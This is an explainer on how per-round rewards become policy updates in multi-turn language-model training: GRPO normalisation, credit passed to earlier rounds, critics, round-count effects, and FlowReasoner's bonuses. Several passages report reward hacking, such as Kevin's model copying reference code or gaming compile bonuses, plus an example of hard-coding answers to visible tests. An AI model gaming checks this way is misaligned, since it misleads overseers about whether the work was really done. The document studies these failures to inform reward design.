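# Per-round rewards in language-model training, and what diversity and complexity bonuses do to them

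## Background: how rewards train a language model over several rounds

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score, called the reward, is a number given by a checking program, a person or another model. In the simplest case, the model answers once and gets one reward. On many tasks, it makes an attempt, gets feedback and revises, and the designer can give every attempt a reward. Some designers also add terms that have little to do with whether the answer is right, such as a bonus for outputs that differ from one another or for programs with a more elaborate structure. The effect of such a bonus depends heavily on the few calculations that turn rewards into changes to the model.

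Suppose the task is to write a program that reads dates in several formats and converts them all to one. The model writes a first version, which passes four of ten automatic tests. It receives the six failures as text and writes a second version, which passes eight. This continues for perhaps five versions. Each version together with its feedback is a round (many papers say "turn"), and the sequence of rounds in one attempt at the task is a trajectory. *MURPHY* (2025), a method for training on this loop, describes it as the typical set-up for coding agents, with error messages and failing test cases as the feedback.

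*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model over several rounds to write GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. For each task, the model produced 16 trajectories of four rounds, and each round was scored separately. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation. On 100 new tasks, the share solved by at least one of 16 trajectories rose from 56% before training to 82% after. A version trained on single attempts also reached 82%, but its kernels ran at 0.85 times the speed of the standard implementation, compared with 1.10 times for the model trained over several rounds.

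### From a reward to a change in the model

The model under training is the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, the billions of numbers that training changes. Given the text so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program is a long run of tokens drawn one after another. A test result contains no instruction for changing θ. The policy gradient supplies the link, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives it in this form:

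$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here J(θ) is the average reward the policy earns, s_t is the text before position t, including any test results, and a_t is the token the policy produced there. The factor after A_t is the direction to move the parameters to make that token more likely. A_t is the advantage, a signed number whose sign determines whether the update moves the parameters in that direction or the opposite one, and whose size scales the update. The expectation is an average over trajectories, estimated in practice from the few the system has just sampled.

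The advantage could be the reward itself, but Lambert explains that rewards from a small sample are noisy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. For example, if two outputs earn rewards of 10 and 11, training on the raw rewards strongly raises the probability of both. If the mean of 10.5 is subtracted first, training raises the probability of the output that earned 11 and lowers the probability of the other.

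Older systems train a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and compared outputs with one another. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for the same task and gives output i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

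A trajectory on the date task earns a reward of 1 if its final program passes every test and 0 otherwise. If four trajectories earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token the model wrote in the first and fourth trajectories, including comments, gets +1, and every token it wrote in the other two gets −1. These values use the standard deviation that divides by the number of trajectories, as *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines it. Software that divides by one less than that number gives advantages of ±0.87 and the same ranking.

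A trajectory's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If all four trajectories succeed, or all four fail, Tao and colleagues set every advantage to zero, so the task rewards from that group have no effect. A rare success also gets a larger advantage than a common one. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

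Clipping is one of two restraints that GRPO puts on the update. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a system often takes several gradient steps on the same batch of trajectories, and each step moves the policy further from the version that produced them. To limit this movement, GRPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage is not pushed up any further once the ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage is not pushed down any further once the ratio drops below 0.8. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the full correction still applies. Clipping has no effect on the first step, when the ratio is 1. Shao and colleagues took only one step per batch, so it can hardly have mattered in their run.

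The other restraint, which acts over the whole run, is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient times the KL divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over the next token. Shao and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.04. Lambert notes that many training runs for reasoning now turn the penalty off, and Baronio and colleagues also turned it off. When their runs became unstable, they tried coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, which slowed learning without stabilizing it.

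### One reward at the end, or one for every round

In the worked example, each trajectory received a single reward, for its final program. This is outcome supervision, and it is attractive because the final check is usually the one thing the designer trusts. But it gives every round the same credit or blame, which becomes a bigger problem as the number of rounds grows. Suppose a trajectory fixes the handling of leap years in round 2, then breaks the parsing of month names in round 5, and fails. All five rounds get the same negative advantage, so training makes the good fix less likely along with the mistake. Tao and colleagues describe the same problem in agents that search the web, where training penalizes useful searches in failed runs and rewards pointless ones in successful runs.

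Such errors tend to cancel over enough trajectories, because good fixes turn up more often in successes than in failures, but the number of trajectories needed can be large. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit, puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 rounds and routinely at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. Zhang argues that if all rounds share one advantage, the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and at 100 rounds the signal-to-noise ratio for any one action is roughly a hundred times worse than in single-round training. The factor of a hundred comes from a scaling argument and shouldn't be expected to hold exactly, but the direction is less controversial. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also treats long interactions with sparse final rewards as the harder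 case, and adds that most evaluations still measure only final success, which leaves open whether the decisions along the way improved.

Process supervision gives a reward to each step or round. Shao and colleagues tried it on mathematics because they suspected that a single reward at the end gave too little guidance for complex problems. On the date task, the rewards for the first two rounds could be the shares of tests passed, 0.4 and 0.8. Turning these rewards into advantages also requires choosing which rewards to compare with each other and how much credit an early round gets for rewards in later rounds.

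Those choices also affect how a model spreads its effort across rounds. *MusaCoder* (2026), another system for writing GPU kernels, emphasizes the first round. Its designers argue that rewarding only the last or best round would encourage careless first attempts followed by heavy reliance on feedback, and that each extra round takes time to compile and check.

### Where the rewards for single rounds come from

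One source of per-round rewards is a process reward model (PRM), a model trained to score intermediate steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) contrasts it with the outcome reward model, which scores only final answers. In the traditional design that Lambert describes, the PRM labels each step as incorrect, neutral or correct when the step ends. The label applies to that step alone, and a correct step can still fail to bring the model closer to a solution.

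People can be paid to write the step labels used to train a PRM. Zhang describes a cheaper method, Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations from a given step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its model writes a verdict on each step and then one on the final answer, and only the last verdict earns a reward. The idea is that checking the steps properly helps the model judge the answer, so training reinforces the checking too. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a four-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions, ahead of every other trained PRM in the comparison.

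When a computer can run the output, rewards can come more directly from the environment, based on whether the code compiles, whether it passes tests, and how fast it runs. For search agents, Tao and colleagues use something in between. After each tool call, they measure the probability that a frozen model assigns to the known correct answer, and they reward the change in that probability. All of these sources are proxies. Tao and colleagues warn that a PRM's scores may drift away from final correctness, and a test measures only what its writer thought to test.

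### Added terms, gaming and collapse

An auxiliary term is any reward added to the task reward. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives an early example for two rounds. The models answered a problem, received a general instruction to look for mistakes, and answered again. The second answer received a reward for correctness plus a constant α times the change in correctness from the first answer. If α is 2, the second-round reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for repeating a right answer, and −2 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

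*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward treats all correct solutions alike, so it does not favour keeping several of them. A bonus for distinctness can add that preference, and a bonus for complexity can add a preference for complex structure. However, the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that each added component gives the policy something new to exploit. Baronio and colleagues saw this when they rewarded kernels for merely compiling or running. The model over-optimised for those intermediate goals and produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

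Gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without doing what the designer wanted to encourage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several mechanisms, including exploiting a learned scorer, exploiting visible tests, and tampering with the environment that runs the code. On the date task, a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints stored answers would be exploiting visible tests.

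Scoring each output relative to its group helps such tricks spread. If one output in a group of four copies the reference implementation instead of writing a kernel, and the other three try to write one and fail, the copy is the only output with a positive reward and would get the +1.73 computed above. Baronio and colleagues often saw this copying in early experiments with a smaller model. They switched to a stronger base model, which more often succeeded without such tricks. Even that model sometimes rewrote the easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones to the standard library, until stricter checks gave such answers a reward of zero.

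"Collapse" has two meanings in this literature. In the first, often called diversity collapse or mode collapse, the model solves the task in fewer and fewer ways. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) quantifies this with an effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy of the distribution of correct and valid solutions across strategies. If the model uses four strategies equally, the effective number is 4. If one strategy accounts for 97% of the correct solutions and the other three for 1% each, it is about 1.2. This definition of collapse excludes a rise in the success rate, which is ordinary learning, and a more uniform way of writing out the same strategies.

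In the second meaning, the model settles into degenerate behavior. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent that stopped acting: between training steps 17 and 25, its rounds per trajectory fell from 9.0 to 1.0 and its reward dropped to a tenth of its earlier value. Nearly every group then consisted entirely of failures, so the advantages went to zero, and the KL term, which had climbed to 150 times its initial level, dominated the update. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses* (2026) reports small models whose entire output shrank to a start-of-tool-call marker followed immediately by an end-of-message marker.

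A model can also develop a habit while its reward rises, which makes the habit harder to spot. Kumar and colleagues found that under ordinary two-round training, their model gave its best answer first and then changed it little, if at all. Accuracy rose in both rounds, but the gain from the first round to the second did not grow. On the training problems, a good first answer and a poor one that is later improved can earn equally high rewards, so the reward did not favor learning to revise. They used their bonus for change to try to encourage revision.

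### What each kind of evidence can establish

Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 1 produce advantages of ±1, which can be derived without an experiment. Such a derivation shows what the update does with given rewards, but not how often those rewards occur in training or whether the effect is large enough to notice. Theorems about reward terms can also describe the best possible behaviour, but only under conditions that a particular training run may not meet.

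Controlled experiments estimate the size of one ingredient's effect by changing it and holding the rest fixed. Zhang keeps the model, data, optimiser and number of trajectories the same. Kumar and colleagues trained their system with and without the bonus for change. Accuracy rose from the first answer to the second by 4.4 percentage points with the bonus and 2.6 without it. First-round accuracy was 60.0% in both cases, so the gains are directly comparable, but the difference between them amounts to nine problems in a test set of 500.

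*Kevin* is a report from people building a system, and its account of the compilation bonus is good evidence that such a bonus can go wrong in a realistic setting. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens or which features of the set-up were responsible, because Baronio and colleagues changed several things as they went and say that limited computing power kept them from more exhaustive comparisons.

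## How per-round rewards are normalised and passed back to earlier rounds

Which rewards are compared, and how much credit is passed back to earlier rounds, can change whether training makes a given program more or less likely. Suppose the model makes two attempts at the date task, with three rounds each, and the reward for a round is the share of the ten tests its program passes. Attempt A scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and attempt B scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, so A leads for the first two rounds but B finishes higher. A real group would have perhaps 8 or 64 attempts, but using two keeps the arithmetic simple.

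### Pooling all the rewards

Shao and colleagues put every step reward from every output in the group into one pool. They subtract the pool's mean μ from each reward and divide by the pool's standard deviation σ. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps:

$$\tilde r_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k}-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{i,t}=\sum_{k=t}^{T_i}\tilde r_{i,k}$$

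Here i indexes the trajectory, k and t are round numbers, and T_i is the number of rounds in trajectory i. A sum from the current round to the last is called the reward-to-go. It credits a round for what it made possible later and leaves out earlier scores, which the round could not have affected. For A and B together, μ is 0.483 and σ is 0.291.

| | A, round 1 | A, round 2 | A, round 3 | B, round 1 | B, round 2 | B, round 3 |
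|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Normalised score | −0.97 | 0.06 | 1.09 | −1.32 | −0.29 | 1.43 |
| Advantage | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.09 | −0.17 | 1.15 | 1.43 |

A's third program was worse than B's, yet its advantage is +1.09, so training makes it more likely. This happens because scores rise over the rounds, and both third-round attempts scored at least 0.8, well above the mean of 0.483. The two second rounds get the same advantage because 0.5 + 0.8 equals 0.4 + 0.9.

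Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, a system for training models on multi-round social dialogue, rewrite the pooled advantage in a form that makes the bar explicit. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - n_{i,t}\,\mu}{\sigma}$$

where R is the reward-to-go of the raw scores and n is the number of rounds left, counting the current one. Pooling therefore sets a baseline of 0.483 for every remaining round: 1.45 in round 1, 0.97 in round 2 and 0.48 in round 3. The average reward-to-go in the example is 1.45, 1.30 and 0.85. The baseline is exactly right for the first round and too low for the other two.

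Wang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of rounds, this is mostly harmless on average. If the group's trajectories are independent and the update involves no clipping, the expected gradient points in the correct direction, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. The low bar in round 3 adds the same amount to the advantage of every program the model might have written there. Because the probabilities of those programs must add up to 1, the effect of this addition cancels out when averaged over the model's own choices. The remaining error arises because each trajectory's own rewards are included in the mean and standard deviation used to normalise them.

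The theorem applies to one task at a time. Each task has its own σ. Dividing by it gives tasks with closely bunched scores more weight in a batch than their raw rewards would, which the designer may or may not want.

The cancellation also happens only on average. A group contains a handful of programs, and the surplus goes to whichever ones the system happened to sample. Wang and colleagues derive how much noise the pooled baseline adds compared with a baseline that predicts the expected reward-to-go exactly. The added noise is proportional to the square of the gap between the two baselines. In round 3 that gap is 0.85 − 0.48, or about 0.37, while A and B each differ from the round's average by only 0.05. The square of the gap is more than fifty times the square of those differences, which are what training is supposed to learn from. This factor is a rough guide because the derivation assumes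 that noise from different rounds is uncorrelated and that the size of a round's gradient is unrelated to luck in that round.

### Comparing each round only with itself

In *Teaching an Agent to Sketch One Part at a Time*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2026) compute a separate mean and standard deviation for each round. Their model adds one part of a drawing per round, and the main reward measures how closely the canvas resembles a reference drawing with the same parts. They use each round's normalised reward as its advantage, without adding rewards from later rounds. This gives +1, +1 and −1 for A and −1, −1 and +1 for B, so training now discourages A's weaker last program.

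The method suits their task unusually well because every trajectory in a group draws the same number of parts and every intermediate canvas has a reference, so each round's score is meaningful on its own. Earlier rounds still receive some information from the finished sketch. Du and colleagues include a smaller term in every round's reward that compares the number of strokes in the finished sketch with the number in the reference, because stroke counts for single parts were too noisy.

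Per-round normalisation discards the size of the differences between scores. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so two attempts always get +1 and −1 unless they tie. Scores of 0.500 and 0.501 produce the same advantages as 0.1 and 0.9. The effect is less extreme in a larger group, but the typical advantage in a round is still about 1 in size whether the scores range over 0.8 or 0.008. With ten tests, two different scores are at least 0.1 apart, which limits the problem. A learned image-similarity score has no minimum gap, and small differences in it may be mostly noise.

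Adding scores that were normalised round by round can reverse the ranking of two trajectories. Suppose A scores 0.21, 0.41 and 0.60 and B scores 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90. B's total is higher by 0.28. After per-round normalisation, A's total is +1 and B's is −1, because each of A's two leads of 0.01 now counts as much as B's lead of 0.30. Pooling the scores from all rounds before normalising keeps the original ranking when trajectories have the same number of rounds, because every score is shifted and scaled by the same amounts.

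*ToolVerse* (2026), a method for agents that use tools over many rounds, applies the usual rule for ties to each round separately, setting the advantage to zero when the rewards are equal. It also adds a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, which stops a rounding error from becoming a full-sized advantage.

Another problem is that a round's score partly reflects earlier rounds. In round 2, A gets +1 and B gets −1 because A started from a better program, although both improved their programs by 0.3. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), which covers long dialogues with agents, instead normalises the change in reward since the previous round. Under that rule, A and B both get zero in round 2. In round 3, A gained 0.3 and B gained 0.5, so A gets −1 and B gets +1.

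Rewarding improvement lets a model increase its reward by failing first and recovering afterwards. If the previous round was infeasible, *TRIP-Bench* therefore subtracts the best score any trajectory in the group got in that round, which removes most of the benefit of an easy recovery.

Neither version credits an early round for a later success. B's second program scored only 0.4, but suppose the model had spent that round reorganising the code so that the last fixes became easy. A purely local advantage of −1 would discourage the reorganisation, while the reward-to-go would at least rank B's second round equal to A's.

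### Normalising by round and still passing credit back

Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, keep the separate comparison for each round, then add up the normalised values from the current round onwards. Their models answer questions by searching, and each search is rewarded by how much it changes the probability of the known answer, much as in Tao and colleagues' system. With this calculation, A's scores would become +1, 0 and −1, and B's would become −1, 0 and +1.

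They justify the separate comparison with a proof that pooling favours some positions. In a large group, the expected pooled value of a reward in round t is

$$\frac{\mu_t-\bar\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ_t is the mean for that round and μ̄ is the mean of the pool. If the round averages in the example held for a large group with the same σ, an average third program would get +1.26 and an average first program −1.15, regardless of how well the model had done relative to what was possible in that round. Chen and colleagues call this a systematic positional bias.

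This is compatible with the theorem that pooling preserves the direction of the expected gradient, because the two results concern different averages. An offset that applies equally to every possible answer in a round changes the average advantage but not the average gradient. When the number of rounds is fixed, the argument for per-round normalisation therefore has to rest on noise in groups of realistic size. That argument is reasonable, but the positional result does not establish how much the noise reduces accuracy. If the number of rounds varies, the offset can also bias the gradient.

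Comparing by round number also assumes that two trajectories in the same round are in similar situations. Chen and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the text of a round overlapped between trajectories for the same question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.42 by the fifth, so round number is a decent guide to similarity early on but a weaker one later. Across all rounds, the overlap averaged 0.62 between rounds with the same number and 0.38 between rounds with different numbers.

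Fewer trajectories also reach the later rounds. If only one reaches a round, Chen and colleagues set its process signal to zero and rely on the reward for the final answer. If two do, they normalise as usual, which gives one +1 and the other −1 unless they tie. They point out that the average is still zero, but this is not very reassuring, since assigning +1 and −1 at random would also average zero. Their better argument is that the reward for the final answer, which they compare across the whole group, will often dominate in such cases. *TRIP-Bench* uses a stricter rule, normalising a round only if at least half of the group's trajectories can be scored there.

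Summation puts rounds on different scales because earlier rounds add up more values. With six rounds, the first gets a sum of six values and the last gets only one. If the values are independent with variance 1, a sum of n values has variance n, so Chen and colleagues divide the sum by √n to bring the variance back to 1. They also allow for some correlation between rounds, which makes the rescaled variance 1 + (n − 1)δ, where δ is the average covariance. With δ at 0.2, the first of six rounds has a rescaled variance of 2 and the last has 1, so the correction can leave a fair amount of the imbalance in place.

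### Predicting the baseline instead

Round number is a crude description of a situation. A learned value model, or critic, can read the whole interaction so far and predict how much reward is still to come. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, use a critic that makes one prediction per round, just before the model answers. PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, is the older method from which GRPO descends. If V_t is the prediction before round t, the critic's surprise in that round is

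$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

and the advantage is a weighted sum of surprises:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how much the advantage depends on observed later rewards rather than the critic's predictions. When both are 1 and the prediction after the last round is zero, the predictions for later rounds cancel and the advantage is the reward-to-go minus V_t.

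A starts the third round with a program that scores 0.5, and B starts with one that scores 0.4. A good critic might predict final scores of 0.88 for A and 0.82 for B, which makes their third-round advantages −0.08 and +0.08. Unlike the pooled mean or the round's mean of 0.85, the critic's baseline accounts for A's higher starting score. It also preserves the size of the difference.

Li and colleagues use one prediction per round because the steps are uneven when a critic predicts after every token. The text grows by one token at a time within an answer, but a whole block of test results or tool output arrives at once between answers. They argue that a critic trained on both kinds of step drifts towards an average and becomes less accurate. When each step is a round, all steps have the same form, with the history so far followed by a complete answer.

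PPO needs a critic, the extra network that GRPO dropped, and the critic's predictions have to be good. When λ is 1, a poor prediction adds noise but does not bias the gradient, because the prediction depends only on what came before the answer. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors enter the advantage itself. Wang and colleagues chose PPO with λ at 0.95, but they state that their proof for PPO requires a perfect critic and λ equal to 1, and does not cover clipping.

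Some methods get some of the critic's benefit without training one. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, describe an earlier method, GiGPO, that groups actions taken from exactly the same state in different trajectories, so an action from a state that only one trajectory visits has nothing to be compared with. Their own method takes each trajectory's reward-to-go and subtracts a weighted average of the group's rewards-to-go at the same step, with more weight on trajectories whose current states share more vocabulary with its own. With equal weights and no discount, A would get +0.05, 0 and −0.05, and B would get −0.05, 0 and +0.05. They do not divide this part of the advantage by a standard deviation, so small differences stay small.

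As the formula is written, the weighted average includes the trajectory under evaluation, which is perfectly similar to itself. With the paper's settings, a group of eight and a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others, the trajectory makes up about 95% of its own baseline, so its step-level advantage is close to zero. This is a sensible default when nothing comparable is available, but it means the model learns little from unusual states through this part of the advantage.

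### One reward copied to every round

Under outcome supervision, the final rewards are the last scores, 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so all of B's rounds get +1 and all of A's get −1, including A's two better programs. The order of copying and normalising matters only when trajectories differ in length.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses a common variant that copies the reward to every round before computing the mean and standard deviation over all the copies, so a trajectory with six rounds enters the mean six times. For example, a group might contain one success that took two rounds and one failure that took six. The mean reward is 0.5 when counted by trajectory, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Counting by round lowers the mean to 2/8, or 0.25, and changes the advantages to +1.73 and −0.58. One success among four trajectories would give the same values, because a quarter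 of the rounds belong to the success.

This balances successes and failures across rounds. Two rounds at +1.73 and six at −0.58 sum to zero, whereas two at +1 and six at −1 would sum to −4. If the success had been the six-round trajectory, its rounds would each have received +0.58 and the failure's two rounds −1.73. The strength of the signal for a success therefore depends on how many rounds the failures took.

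Advantages that balance across rounds may not balance across each kind of text within them. The paper proves that the summed advantage on tool-call tokens is negative exactly when failed trajectories contain more of those tokens per round than successful ones. Suppose the successful trajectory used 50 such tokens in each of its 2 rounds, and the failed one used 100 in each of its 6. The sum is 100 × 1.73 − 600 × 0.58, or about −173. The update therefore discourages the sampled tool calls overall, including ones that ran correctly before an unrelated mistake. Retries make this worse, because a failed call often leads to another call, and if the trajectory still fails, every retry gets the same negative advantage.

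The paper's remedy adds the same amount to the advantage of every tool-call token in the group, just enough that their average is no longer negative. Here that amount is 173/700, or about 0.25, which raises the advantage of tool calls to 1.98 in the success and −0.33 in the failure without changing the difference between them.

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) presents a way to keep a group of trajectories useful for training even when they all have the same outcome. The method assigns the outcome reward only to the last round and adds separately verified rewards at the rounds that earned them. Each reward counts towards its own round and all earlier ones. If two trajectories both fail, their outcome rewards cancel out, but differences in verified progress still distinguish them.

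### The process reward already inside GRPO

Outcome supervision gives each trajectory a single advantage, but the resulting update is less uniform than this implies. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO with a single final reward is equivalent to a form of process supervision whenever trajectories in a group begin with the same tokens.

Suppose trajectories A and B begin their first programs with the same 40 tokens and then diverge. If the final scores are the only rewards, each token in this shared opening gets an advantage of −1 in A and +1 in B. Each token and the text before it are the same in both trajectories, so the two updates are equal and opposite, and they cancel. The opening's effective advantage is therefore zero, the same as if its reward were the average outcome of the trajectories that share it.

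The same argument covers the general case. If each trajectory is divided into stretches according to which other trajectories share its text up to that point, and each stretch receives the average final reward of those trajectories, the training objective is unchanged. In effect, the group contains several continuations of a shared opening, and their average reward estimates how promising that opening was. Math-Shepherd samples continuations specifically to make this kind of estimate, while GRPO gets a rougher one from the samples it already draws for training.

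The proof assumes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect, and a loss that weights every token in the group equally. Neither assumption is unusual. How much the result matters depends on how much text the trajectories share. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six trajectories had a shared opening, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. This is weak evidence, because a group counts even if just two of its trajectories share only their first token. The sharp rise in the share of tokens in common openings as the model's accuracy levelled off is stronger evidence.

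The implicit reward has limited effect in tasks with several rounds. Once A and B have written different first programs, their later rounds cannot share an opening, even if their second programs are identical. Tasks with short, predictable actions are an exception, because whole rounds may be the same. The implicit reward is also based entirely on final outcomes, so it does not include A's early lead of 0.2 to 0.1. Sullivan and Koller suggest that their findings call into question the need to adapt GRPO to step-level rewards, but that seems too strong for tasks where the tests in each round provide information that the final score lacks.

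They also identify what they regard as a flaw. In their example, six trajectories earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The average reward for those three is 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so the shared opening gets an advantage of −0.22 (using the sample standard deviation). This advantage counts three times because three trajectories contain the opening. Training therefore makes the start of the best trajectory less likely.

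Their correction divides each token's contribution by the number of trajectories that share it. The original weighting is justified because an opening that the model samples three times as often should count three times as much in an estimate of the average reward's gradient, and this opening does currently lead to below-average results. Dividing by the count gives up this proportional weighting to improve the chance that the model keeps producing a rare, excellent continuation. The correction helped in an artificial task built so that the best path shared its opening with bad ones. With one of the penalties they tested, ordinary GRPO never produced the best path in the last 50 steps, while the corrected version produced it 75% of the time.

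### When the number of rounds can vary

Suppose A, which like B has so far stopped after three rounds, continues to a fourth, submits the same program again and scores 0.8. The pooled mean rises to 0.529. The advantage of A's first round, which is also A's total, rises from 0.17 to 0.64, and the advantage of its third round rises from 1.09 to 1.86. The fourth round achieved nothing new, but training now favours A's earlier rounds more strongly, including whatever in round 3 led it to continue.

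If the fourth program had scored 0.3 instead, A's total would have fallen to −0.10, below B's. Each round adds (r − μ)/σ to the sum, so an extra round raises the total if its reward is above the pooled mean μ and lowers it if the reward is below.

If the number of rounds is fixed, subtracting the same constant from each round's reward lowers every trajectory's total equally and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the number varies, the total subtracted depends on whether the model chooses to stop, so it no longer acts as a baseline. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) states more generally that shifting every reward by the same amount changes the underlying problem when episodes can end. Wang and colleagues assume a fixed number of rounds in their theorem, although their dialogues may end early once the goal is reached.

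Summing normalised rewards can encourage the model to continue or to stop, depending on the pattern of rewards. In revision tasks, scores tend to climb, so late rounds are usually above the mean and summing encourages the model to keep going. If the only reward comes at the end, most rounds score zero, and each of them lowers the total, which encourages the model to stop. For example, if a quick success has rewards 0, 1 and a slow one has rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, the mean is 0.33 and the normalised totals are +0.71 for the quick success and −0.71 for the slow one. A designer may want to favour quick successes, but quick failures are also penalised less than slow ones, which encourages the model to give up on hard tasks.

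Per-round normalisation removes the penalty for extra rounds, because an average extra round contributes zero whatever its raw score. It also removes the credit for reaching a higher-scoring round. Suppose some trajectories stop in round 3 with a score of 0.5, and the rest continue to round 4 and all score 0.9. The trajectories in round 4 tie with one another, so the round adds nothing to their totals, even though continuing was clearly right. A final reward compared across the whole group, like the one Chen and colleagues add, can restore that credit. Their division by √n weakens the incentive to prolong a trajectory but doesn't remove it, since three rounds at +1 each give 1.73 after rescaling and nine give 3.

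*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that operate computers, averages the step scores within a trajectory instead of summing them, so that extra steps of equal quality don't increase the reward. When scores rise over a trajectory, however, an agent can still increase its reward by repeating its latest program. Submitting the 0.8 program again raises A's average from 0.50 to 0.575. Under averaging, an extra round increases the reward if it scores above the trajectory's own mean, rather than the pooled mean.

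Length can also matter after the advantages have been computed. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses, so each token in a short response carries more weight. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among incorrect ones. The paper judges the effect to be modest in GRPO, where the two biases roughly balance. Weighting all tokens equally avoids this bias but gives long trajectories more influence overall. If the long ones are mostly failures that used many tools, this further discourages tool calls.

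This arithmetic shows the direction of the incentive for a given set of rewards, but not whether a model will follow it. To learn to pad, the model must be able to decide when to stop, and it must sometimes add a redundant round by chance so that training can reinforce it. A system that always runs four rounds, as *Kevin* does, doesn't give the model that choice. A limit on total text, a test suite that rejects repeated programs or a strong reward for the final result could each outweigh the incentive to pad. Training runs are needed to measure how large the effect is after a few hundred updates, and whether the cleaner signal from per-round comparison justifies amplifying the noise.

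## FlowReasoner: a system that rewards correctness, complexity and diversity in every round

In *FlowReasoner* (April 2025), Gao, Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write workflows, which are programs that call other language models in a set order to solve a task. The model revises each workflow over ten rounds. Each round's reward combines correctness with scores for diversity and for the complexity of the workflow's code. The system is a practical example of pooled normalisation with two auxiliary terms, but the published results make it hard to tell what effect those terms had.

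### A new workflow for every query

FlowReasoner takes its building blocks from an earlier system, *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which defines a workflow as a series of nodes connected by edges. Each node is one call to a language model, with its own prompt and settings, and the edges determine the order of the calls. *AFlow* represents the edges as code because code can express sequences, conditions and loops. For the date task, a workflow might prompt a model for a program, run the tests, and prompt for a revision if any test fails, up to three times. *AFlow* also provides ready-made operators for common patterns, such as reviewing an answer or merging several answers. FlowReasoner uses six of these operators, including one that runs code against test cases.

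FlowReasoner designs a workflow for each query, whereas AFlow searches for one that suits a whole class of problems. The designer, which Gao and colleagues call a meta-agent, has 7 or 14 billion parameters and is the only model that is trained. A separate worker model, OpenAI's o1-mini in the main experiments, answers the workflow's model calls. In each round the meta-agent writes a workflow, and the system runs it three times and returns the results to the meta-agent as feedback.

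The meta-agent first learned to imitate about 1,400 examples that DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, had generated through the same process of repeated revision. It then trained with reinforcement learning, the only stage that used the complexity and diversity scores.

For a task that involved generating, saving and plotting traffic data, the 14B model wrote a workflow with nested loops. The inner loop made up to three attempts at the program, testing each one and adding an analysis of the error to the next prompt. A final call then chose among the results. The model wrote a much shorter workflow for splitting a string into words. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that it adapts the workflow's structure to the difficulty of the task. They may well be right, but these are two selected examples, and the model could have picked up the habit from DeepSeek-R1 before any complexity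 score applied.

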